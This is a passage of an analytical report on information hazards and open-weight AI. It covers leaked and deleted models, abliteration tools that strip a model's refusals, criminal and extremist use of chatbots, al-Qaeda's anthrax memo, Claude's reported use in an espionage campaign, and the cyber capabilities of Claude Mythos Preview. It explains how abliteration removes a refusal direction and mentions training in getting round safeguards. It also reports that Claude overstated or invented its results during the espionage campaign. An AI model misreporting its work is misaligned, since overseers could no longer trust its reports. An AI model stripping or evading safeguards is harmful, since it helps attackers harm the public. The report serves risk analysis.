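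Stanford also put a demonstration of Alpaca online but took it down within days. In their letter, the senators attributed the removal to incorrect information and "troubling responses", and an article they cited also mentioned rising costs. The public could no longer use Stanford's copy, but the examples and training code stayed on GitHub. Other developers soon adapted the training method to run on a single gaming graphics card. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but developers could still train new models on the answers it had generated for Stanford.

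The Stanford team used LLaMA for research, as Meta had intended. The team's recipe was of little use without a good base model, but the leak had just made one available to everybody else. Someone with the leaked weights and the recipe could build a passable assistant for a few hundred dollars, or less by reusing the 52,000 examples. In the earlier formula, having both the weights and the recipe raised s (the chance of success) and lowered C (the cost) for people who could never have trained LLaMA themselves.

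### Models deleted by their own publishers

Some publishers have deleted models they had released openly. Examples include Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images from text descriptions; WizardLM-2, a language model; and VibeVoice, which turns a script into a long spoken conversation.

| Model | Publisher | Time online | Publisher's reason | Where copies remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway | About 22 months, until August 2024 | None given | Other accounts on Hugging Face, image-model sites, users' computers |
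| WizardLM-2 | Microsoft | About a day, in April 2024 | The team had missed a required test for toxic output | Other accounts on Hugging Face |
| VibeVoice | Microsoft | Under two weeks, until September 2025 | People had used it in ways Microsoft had not intended | Copies of the code on GitHub and of the weights on Hugging Face |

Runway may have removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 because of its training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse images in the dataset used to train the model. It recommended that sites stop distributing versions without safety measures where they could. Runway removed the model eight months later and did not say whether this was why.

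Even a day was too long for WizardLM-2. A simple calculation shows why speed matters and why it so rarely suffices. Suppose n people have downloaded a model before its publisher deletes it, and each has a probability p of putting their copy back online. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person holding a copy independently has a 1% chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for 10 holders, 63% for 100 and over 99.99% for 1,000. A popular model can pass 1,000 downloads within hours. In practice, news of a deletion encourages people to save and share copies, which makes the model even harder for its publisher to withdraw.

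Microsoft had released WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice under licences that let anyone redistribute them, so it could not demand the removal of reposted copies as Meta had done with LLaMA. Licences that restrict use may not help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese users put Meta's open models to military purposes that the licence prohibited. A publisher also cannot easily check whether someone who promised to delete a copy has done so.

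Deleting a model breaks its official link. Programs that fetched Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway's page stopped working until someone pointed them to another copy. This mostly inconvenienced ordinary users, many of whom were doing nothing harmful. After WizardLM-2 was deleted, people also kept using copies of it without the results of a safety test that Microsoft had skipped before release.

### Removing a model's safeguards

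People who hold the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. They used to do this mainly by retraining the model on examples of harmful answers, or on data with all the refusals removed. A newer method, abliteration, needs no retraining. It builds on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and his colleagues that a small part of a language model's internals could determine whether it refused a request.

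A model represents a request internally as a long list of numbers, x. By comparing the lists for harmful and harmless requests, researchers can find a direction, r, that is associated with refusing. Abliteration removes whatever part of x lies in that direction:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

Here r has length 1. In a toy model where x has only two numbers, if x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then x · r is 3 and x′ is (0, 4). This removes the part that triggered a refusal and leaves the rest unchanged. Real models do not separate refusal from everything else so neatly, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that abliteration can make a large model perform worse.

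A free tool called Heretic automates the process. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a user types two lines of instructions, and the tool can finish in a few minutes. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic".

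Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had already counted 11,598 uncensored models on the site, but their broader definition included models that never had safeguards. They inferred most cases from a model's ancestry and training data instead of testing it. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

An open model's refusals can now be removed within a month of its release. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and by the end of that month a start-up called Abliteration had launched a version without the original refusals for hacking and security testing, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). Abliteration still blocked some material, including text about child sexual abuse. The US government had just introduced voluntary safety checks for new models, but they did not cover open ones.

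In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Its policy bans models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but a model without refusals was not necessarily designed for either. In November the same developer, Audnai, still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests. Another user offered a version that they said had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one and left the others.

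The removal therefore eliminated one label but very little capability. A more consistent policy would have made stripped models harder to find, but many have spread beyond Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the uncensored models they had identified on five other hosting sites.

In 2026 the Heretic project removed its versions of Meta's Llama models after a legal notice from Meta, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post. The project then put a copy of its code on a German site and began working on ways to avoid depending on any one host. Anyone with Heretic and an ordinary copy of Llama could still recreate the deleted models.

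Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, argues that a few companies should not decide what everyone may ask. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that security researchers use such models to study attacks, but thinks that distributing them freely creates obvious risks. According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Arditi, whose work made abliteration possible, would like a middle way that lets people customise a model without removing every safeguard.

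### Harm traced to the copies

The clearest harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues cite evidence from the Internet Watch Foundation and others that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These images are harmful in themselves, so investigators who find them are observing part of the harm directly.

For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics monitored requests to popular Spaces, which are small apps that run on Hugging Face's own servers, and to some Spaces it had made itself. Of these requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about three in five of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The figures measure requests rather than images produced, and the selected apps do not represent Hugging Face as a whole.

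It is much harder to trace harm to text models. When LLaMA leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Three months later the senators, who had good reason to list serious cases, mentioned Alpaca's bad answers and people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder. They said the full extent of abuse remained to be seen. That suggests the leak did not cause an immediate disaster, but phishing victims rarely learn which model wrote the email, if any did.

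Criminals do use uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on them, including some that offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Experienced forum users taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. But the download figures are a poor measure of criminal use, because the most popular model on the researchers' list, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that developers use for many purposes.

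The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. A member of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone who wanted AI to make scam calls. Neither case shows that anyone was harmed. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI helped with operations, linked to more than 70 deaths. That total covers AI tools in general, so it can't show what stripped open models contributed or whether the attacks would have happened without AI.

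In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The lack of known cases is good evidence that no catastrophe had happened, since one would have been hard to miss, but poor evidence about smaller crimes, because a model on a private computer leaves no logs with a provider.

### What the copies add to existing risks

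Someone who could not download a stripped model could still use a search engine or an ordinary chatbot, or strip a model themselves with existing tools. Tech Against Terrorism's tests support part of this marginal-risk reply.

Researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. When they presented a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose, the share of answers that complied rose from 17% to 42%. Two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. So a user who lies about their purpose can get a lot of help from ordinary models, though removing the safeguards still at least doubles the compliance rate. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the researchers sent each request only once, while a refused user can reword it and try again.

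The same tests suggest that some models provide more than people could easily find by searching. For weapons questions, the researchers compared the answers with what a competent person could find online in a similar time, and 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went further. Only two models in the sample had been deliberately stripped, so at least 13 of those 15 were ordinary releases. Removing every stripped model from Hugging Face would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

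Nobody tried to carry out the instructions. As with the toxic molecules, a better answer does not supply materials or practical skill. Software attacks require less of both. In September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that a stripped version complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. An attacker can run the model repeatedly, and if the attempts were independent, ten would give a 72% chance of at least one success. In practice the model may fail on the same flaw every time. People who have installed the relevant updates should be safe from these attacks.

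The baseline for such comparisons is uncertain. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that estimating marginal risk requires agreement on what attackers could do otherwise, and proposes that developers first specify the attacker's skills, money and time. A skilled criminal can strip a model with Heretic or a similar tool, so a ready-made copy saves them perhaps an hour. Someone who has never installed a model gains more from a copy that works immediately, especially if somebody else hosts it. Woodward similarly distinguishes criminals who could strip a model themselves from the mass distribution of stripped models.

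### Limits on using a copy

A copy is only useful to someone who can run it. The memory needed for the weights is roughly

number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA needs 130 gigabytes of memory at the usual 2 bytes per parameter. Users can compress it to half a byte per parameter with some loss of quality. It then needs about 33 gigabytes, still more than most gaming graphics cards hold. The 7-billion-parameter version, compressed the same way, needs only 3.5 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1,400 gigabytes even with this compression.

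This keeps the largest models off home computers, but the Combating Terrorism Center calls it a logistics barrier, not a safety property. One person with enough hardware could run a stripped model as a paid service for thousands of customers. The authorities could at least shut down such a service if it were in a country willing to do so.

Saved copies also become outdated. The publisher doesn't repair a copy that someone saved in 2023, and the copy has no information about software flaws found since then unless its user supplies it or connects the model to a search tool. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and fix flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open models, which are less than a year behind.

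How much a model's age matters depends on whether the task changes. In hacking, an old model becomes less effective as defenders improve. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 can still make a fake nude as well as it could in 2022, and a 2023 model can still write a scam message asking for money while posing as someone's son. For those uses, old copies remain nearly as useful as they were, although most people will switch to better open models when they appear.

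### Safeguards that survive copying

Because publishers can't recall weights, they have to do the important safety work before release. For example, they can offer a model on their own servers first and publish the weights only after seeing how people use it. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on such staged releases. If Microsoft had done this with VibeVoice, it could have discovered the unintended uses while it could still cut off access.

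Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks, and they still resisted relearning the missing material after being retrained on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of it, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood.

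Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, would not help an attacker much here, because the filtered models never learned the dangerous information. But they could still use such information if it was in the prompt, and none of the defences the researchers tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because a model that learns to find and repair software flaws learns much of what it needs to exploit them.

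## What attackers learned from public warnings

Meta could ask websites to delete LLaMA, but nobody can make attackers give up their beliefs. Those beliefs are also hard to study because attackers seldom write down where their ideas came from. One exception is Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, who wrote to a colleague in 1999 that the group had noticed biological and chemical weapons because its enemies kept voicing their fear of them. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, since the warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to something already known.

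### Al-Zawahiri's memo

The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo by accident. His laptop had broken while he was covering the war in Afghanistan in 2001, so he bought two used computers for $1,100. According to his account in *The Atlantic*, quoted in ArtsJournal (2004), thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell, and al-Zawahiri had been the main user of one.

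*Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reproduces part of the memo, which al-Zawahiri sent to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atef, on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about these weapons. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about them since before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent warnings that such weapons were simple to make from materials anyone could get.

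He did not name the warnings he had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he meant those of William Cohen, then the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. That was a large exaggeration. A photograph of Cohen with the bag later allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

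George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, thought instead that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack showed that such a weapon was feasible, which Cohen's bag of sugar did not. Al-Zawahiri's own words suggest that the warnings prompted the interest, but he was also trying to persuade Atef to back a project, and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for acquiring it.

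The warnings probably steered al-Qaeda towards biology rather than creating its wish to kill large numbers of people. According to Pita and Gunaratna, the structure it adopted in the early 1990s included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. The book led al-Zawahiri to ordinary scientific articles in journals such as *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

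### What al-Qaeda's programme achieved

The programme began in May 1999 under the code name "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri soon judged its early chemical work a waste of effort and money. A videotape from the period shows al-Qaeda members testing a gas on a dog, according to the Combating Terrorism Center.

Al-Zawahiri had written that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach. Al-Qaeda recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate, who travelled to Europe and visited a high-security laboratory. He said he failed to obtain either a dangerous strain of anthrax or a vaccine to protect the staff, and he complained about a lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. Sufaat worked on anthrax in Kandahar for several months in 2001, until the US-led invasion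 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. Malaysian police arrested him that December.

In February 2002 General Tommy Franks, who commanded the US forces, reported that his troops had searched more than 110 sites. They had found evidence that al-Qaeda wanted chemical and biological weapons, but no evidence that it had made any. Three years later a US commission concluded that the biological programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought. It cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated a dangerous agent, but doubted their reliability.

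The warnings had therefore raised interest much more than ability. In the earlier formula, they raised al-Zawahiri's estimate of s, the chance of success, without raising s itself. With V at 100 and C at 20, someone who believes s is 0.5 expects a return of 50 and begins. If s is really 0.02, the project returns 2 on average and loses 18. An exaggerated warning can thus lead an attacker into a bad investment, which is better than a good one. Exaggerating is still risky, because the person giving the warning can't know who is listening. A group with more money or a more capable specialist would have had a higher s, although Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and still obtained only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax.

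Al-Qaeda may have had reasons besides inability for never carrying out such an attack. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that al-Zawahiri cancelled a planned attack on the New York subway for "something better". If al-Qaeda's leaders thought crude poisons were beneath them, warnings about spectacular weapons may have diverted them from simpler attacks. This is speculation and not a safe basis for planning.

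### Interest in AI on criminal forums

Warnings about AI and crime have been frequent since 2022, and researchers can observe some of the response on underground forums and chat channels. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) selected 97,895 threads from a collection of more than 100 million posts on these sites. The threads mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one of them read over 20,000 more discussions.

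New releases and news stories both prompted discussion on the forums. Threads about ChatGPT surged after its release. A few months later, interest rose in WormGPT, one of several chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards. Newspapers and security companies publicised these products heavily, and many forum users asked for free access. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used them to learn hacking or build working tools. Many reviewers said the products were not particularly useful.

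People claiming to have developed one of these chatbots eventually withdrew it and complained about the press coverage. They wrote that it was just an unrestricted language model and that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick. They may have said this to avoid the police, but experienced forum members had already reached the same conclusion. Discussion of such products has declined since early 2024.

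Other topics show the same gap between talk and use. In threads about faked voices and video in corporate fraud, and about attacks on companies' own chatbots, people mostly discussed news reports. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover new software flaws. People did use AI in businesses that were already highly automated and earned little per victim or customer, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. They traded practical advice about these uses, which suggests that adoption is visible on the forums when it happens.

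Lin and colleagues found 32 listings for uncensored models among 16,106 forum listings, and 20 of the 32 promoted an application. These advertisements are evidence of what sellers expect people to want, but they don't show whether buyers were satisfied.

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026. From January, forum users adopted Claude for programming in large numbers, as legitimate programmers were doing. They mostly used it for ordinary code, and beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful from it. The extended data ends before the release of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Anthropic found could write working attacks on known browser flaws, so it cannot show what criminals have learned since.

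The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses closed groups and government hackers. A criminal with a profitable method also has reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if many people had such methods, somebody would be selling tools or lessons. This argument is persuasive for mass-market crime but not for a small, disciplined group.

In one experiment within the study, the researchers asked a language model to label threads, and it put 106 of them in a category for people whom AI had helped overcome a barrier. When the researchers read the threads it had labelled, they found that it had almost always chosen the wrong category. Without that check, the count would have looked like evidence that AI was making criminals more capable.

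### How extremists learned to use AI

In June 2026, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein wrote for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, about extremists' online discussions of AI. They saw jihadist Telegram channels that taught people about AI, and Islamic State supporters asking for advice on uncensored models. Members of the sovereign citizen movement, who reject the government's authority, shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. These examples show that some extremists are interested in AI, but not how common that interest is or whether AI has helped anyone carry out an attack.

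Interviews have revealed more use than the public discussions suggest. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she found both of the group's main factions used AI for weapons support, planning, security and reviews after missions. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one of the former members on why fighters preferred AI to experimenting by themselves: "Trial and error can kill you."

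Former members may exaggerate, and 27 people cannot represent the whole group. Some of the help was also modest. In one case, fighters asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles to jump defensive trenches. Pearl (2026) remarks in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that a reputable book on motorcycles would probably have helped too. Still, Juelich's findings suggest that quiet forums are not proof that attackers aren't using AI.

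The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Islamic State has offered AI training since 2023, including how to get around safeguards, and that it trained Boko Haram commanders. If so, these commanders learned in person from an allied organisation that had begun offering such training within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Public warnings may have prompted the trainers' interest in AI, but the popularity of chatbots would have been enough to do so.

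### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The company had detected the campaign in September and banned the accounts. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes overstated or invented its results.

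Claude mainly ran widely available open-source tools, which let the hackers work on a larger scale without inventing new methods. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that points to a high failure rate, and they note that companies reporting such cases have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Anthropic's account makes its model look powerful and its security team look vigilant, but Anthropic also admits that Claude's safeguards failed, which a company is unlikely to invent.

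Anthropic's report showed anyone who had doubted it that an AI model could do most of the work in a real espionage campaign. The hackers had not needed that proof, because they ran their campaign before Anthropic published anything. As with DeepSeek-R1, a later attack that resembled this one could have been developed independently, so an investigator would need more specific evidence of copying, such as chat logs in which the attackers discuss the report.

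Hughes and colleagues describe no later attack that copied the campaign. Their main data covers the first four weeks after publication, and they found almost no discussion of using AI agents to run criminal operations. Anthropic's release of better models explains the rush to Claude in January 2026 more simply than the report does, although the rush came soon after the report. Legitimate programmers switched at the same time, and most forum users wanted help with ordinary code. None of this rules out an effect on government hackers, who have no reason to discuss their work on public forums.

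### Whether to warn in public

Someone who discovers a danger has to weigh the attackers a warning might attract against the defenders it might prompt. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year and 30% succeed, for 3 successful attacks. A public warning then doubles the attempts to 20. If defenders respond by cutting the success rate to 10%, there will be 2 successful attacks, so the warning has helped. If they only cut it to 20%, there will be 4. In general, a warning reduces the number of successful attacks if

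(attempts after / attempts before) × (success rate after / success rate before) < 1

The people a warning attracts are often less skilled than existing attackers, which lowers the average success rate even if defenders do nothing. But the formula counts every successful attack equally, and one successful biological attack could do more harm than thousands of ordinary break-ins.

Staying silent would have been a poor choice for Anthropic in the espionage case. The hackers already knew their method, and other companies needed to know to look for it. There were too many potential targets for Anthropic to warn them all privately. These organisations could also act on a warning by monitoring their networks and restricting access.

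Cohen's audience could do almost nothing about anthrax. Officials needed to know about the threat, and a democracy can't easily pay for defences that voters have never heard of, so complete silence would have had drawbacks too. But Cohen could have argued for biodefence without suggesting that a bag of powder was enough to kill half a city. Al-Zawahiri's memo is a good reason to leave out claims that a weapon is easy to make, especially when they aren't true. Exaggeration can also mislead defenders. The United States went to war in Iraq partly because it feared that Saddam Hussein would give al-Qaeda weapons that he did not actually have.

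Hughes and colleagues sum up their advice on AI and cybercrime as "don't panic". They found that safeguards were making misuse harder. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around the safeguards were hard to find and usually worked for a week at most. This is useful for attackers to hear too, and a warning that includes a tool's failures, as Anthropic's did, gives them a less flattering picture of it.

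### Measurements that are missing

None of these studies has all four numbers the formula requires for any warning. Forum researchers count conversations rather than attempts. Juelich asked her interviewees who had introduced them to AI. Researchers could ask more former attackers the same question, but people who read a warning, tried something and gave up are much harder to find.

AI companies could count some attempts directly. Pearl describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that in summer 2025 "hundreds" of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, mostly poisons. OpenAI banned them. In July it had announced new protections against people using its models to make biological weapons. The announcement might have given some of these people the idea, or they might have asked anyway. The summer total can't show which, but weekly counts from before and after the announcement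 could help, especially if compared with counts for a dangerous subject that wasn't in the news. OpenAI would also have to allow for journalists and curious users testing the new protections.

Prices are another possible measure. In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for each fake nude, and Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to see whether safeguards are working. If prices rose after a company tightened its safeguards, and demand had not risen too, the images had probably become harder to make.

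Defenders' responses should be easier to measure, since defenders have less reason to hide what they do. Researchers could record how soon after a public warning organisations repair a flaw or begin monitoring for an attack, and compare this with how soon they respond to similar dangers that companies disclosed only in private. Researchers would also need to know when attackers made their first attempt in each case, because a fast repair is of little use if it comes after the attack.

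## Claude Mythos Preview: announced but not released

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find serious flaws in widely used programs and write working attacks on them. It said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it let a few dozen organisations use the model for defence, to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had an AI model that could break into it. Everyone else, including attackers, learned what the model could do but could not use it.

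### What Anthropic showed and what it held back

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It hoped to release models of this class widely eventually, but only with safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

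The public evidence was detailed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. It also produced 181 working attacks on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already repaired, whereas Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had one by morning.

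Carlini and colleagues kept nearly all the details secret because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. For some of them they published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes it, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the document in April. Until then readers have to take Anthropic's word for the contents, which it promised to reveal within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

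In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic held back the data and published the idea. It also hinted at how the capability arose. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody had trained the model specifically for hacking, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work. A rival could infer that its own next model might acquire the skill without special effort.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to get attention. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. The shortage and the danger could both be real, and a company short of computing power might sensibly serve defenders first. But Anthropic benefited if people believed its model was uniquely powerful, so tests by outsiders are more useful than its own.

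### Small models find the same flaws

Two security companies tested whether other models could find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, gave a range of models the relevant pieces of code from Anthropic's public examples. All eight models he tested on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system found it, including OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied more on the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. The larger gpt-oss-120b worked out the flaw in a single run, while Qwen3 32B's output described the code as sound.

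Vidoc Security used two models that anyone could already pay for, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a free coding tool. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in three runs out of three, and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Both models also found a flaw in the checking of security certificates in all three runs. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

The main limit of these tests is that the testers knew the code contained flaws, because Anthropic had said so. Someone looking for unknown flaws has to search millions of lines, nearly all of them sound. A model that calls everything vulnerable would get full marks on a test containing only vulnerable code. Fort later gave his models the repaired FreeBSD code, which is a good check for this. Only gpt-oss-120b and, to a limited extent, Qwen3 32B identified it as safe. In every run, three others, including gpt-oss-20b, produced false arguments that it was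 still vulnerable.

False alarms matter a lot when flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 10 but also flags 90% of the sound functions will produce about 9,000 warnings, so only one in 900 is real. If it flags 1% of the sound functions, it produces about 110 warnings and one in 11 is real. A person could check 110 warnings in a reasonable time, but not 9,000. (Repaired code looks very like the flawed version, so models probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code than they did in Fort's test.)

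Fort replies that the system around the model should do the checking, and that many cheap searches will find more flaws than a single brilliant search. AISLE's earlier work supports him better than the reproduction tests do. The company says it has reported 15 flaws in OpenSSL and five in curl, two heavily examined programs, and it had no announcement from Anthropic to tell it where to look. AISLE also sells a security system, and *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company claimed in June that this system outperformed Mythos in several tests.

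Some attackers may already have had a substitute for part of what Mythos Preview did. The announcement still helped anyone who wanted to reproduce its examples, because they could examine a few lines of code instead of searching a whole operating system. Anthropic limited the harm by giving details only of flaws that maintainers had fixed, but people who had not installed the updates remained exposed.

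### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it by turning it into something that does damage. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence on each skill separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026.

It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. People who had concluded that the two models were equally good were using results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

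The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million of free searching, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. If defenders spend several times as much on searching, they will find more flaws with any decent model.

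The curl project allows a clearer comparison, because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and people had already searched it thoroughly, so the result isn't conclusive. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers.

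Epoch AI concludes that the jump in exploiting flaws was real but that the gain in finding them is unclear. It thinks the model's practical advantage in searching is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. The two skills are connected because a model can confirm that a suspected flaw exists by writing a working attack on it. This fits Fort's results, in which small models could often recognise a flaw when shown it, but most could not tell when it was gone.

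### How quickly rivals caught up

GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That difference could easily be luck, since two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But Mythos Preview also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

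OpenAI developed GPT-5.5 in parallel, since it can't have built the model in response to an announcement made that same month. In June it released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive and more capable version for security work, which Axios reported was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests. For laboratories like OpenAI, f (the belief that the thing is possible) was probably close to 1 before April, and the announcement can't have changed much except the sense of competition.

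Both were hosted models, so their providers could still control who used them. AISI also measured how far open-weight models were behind, and published the results in July 2026 as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or finding a weakness in a website. Of these, 18 were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

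The gap was larger on simulated networks. In ten attempts at The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it. AISI therefore put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

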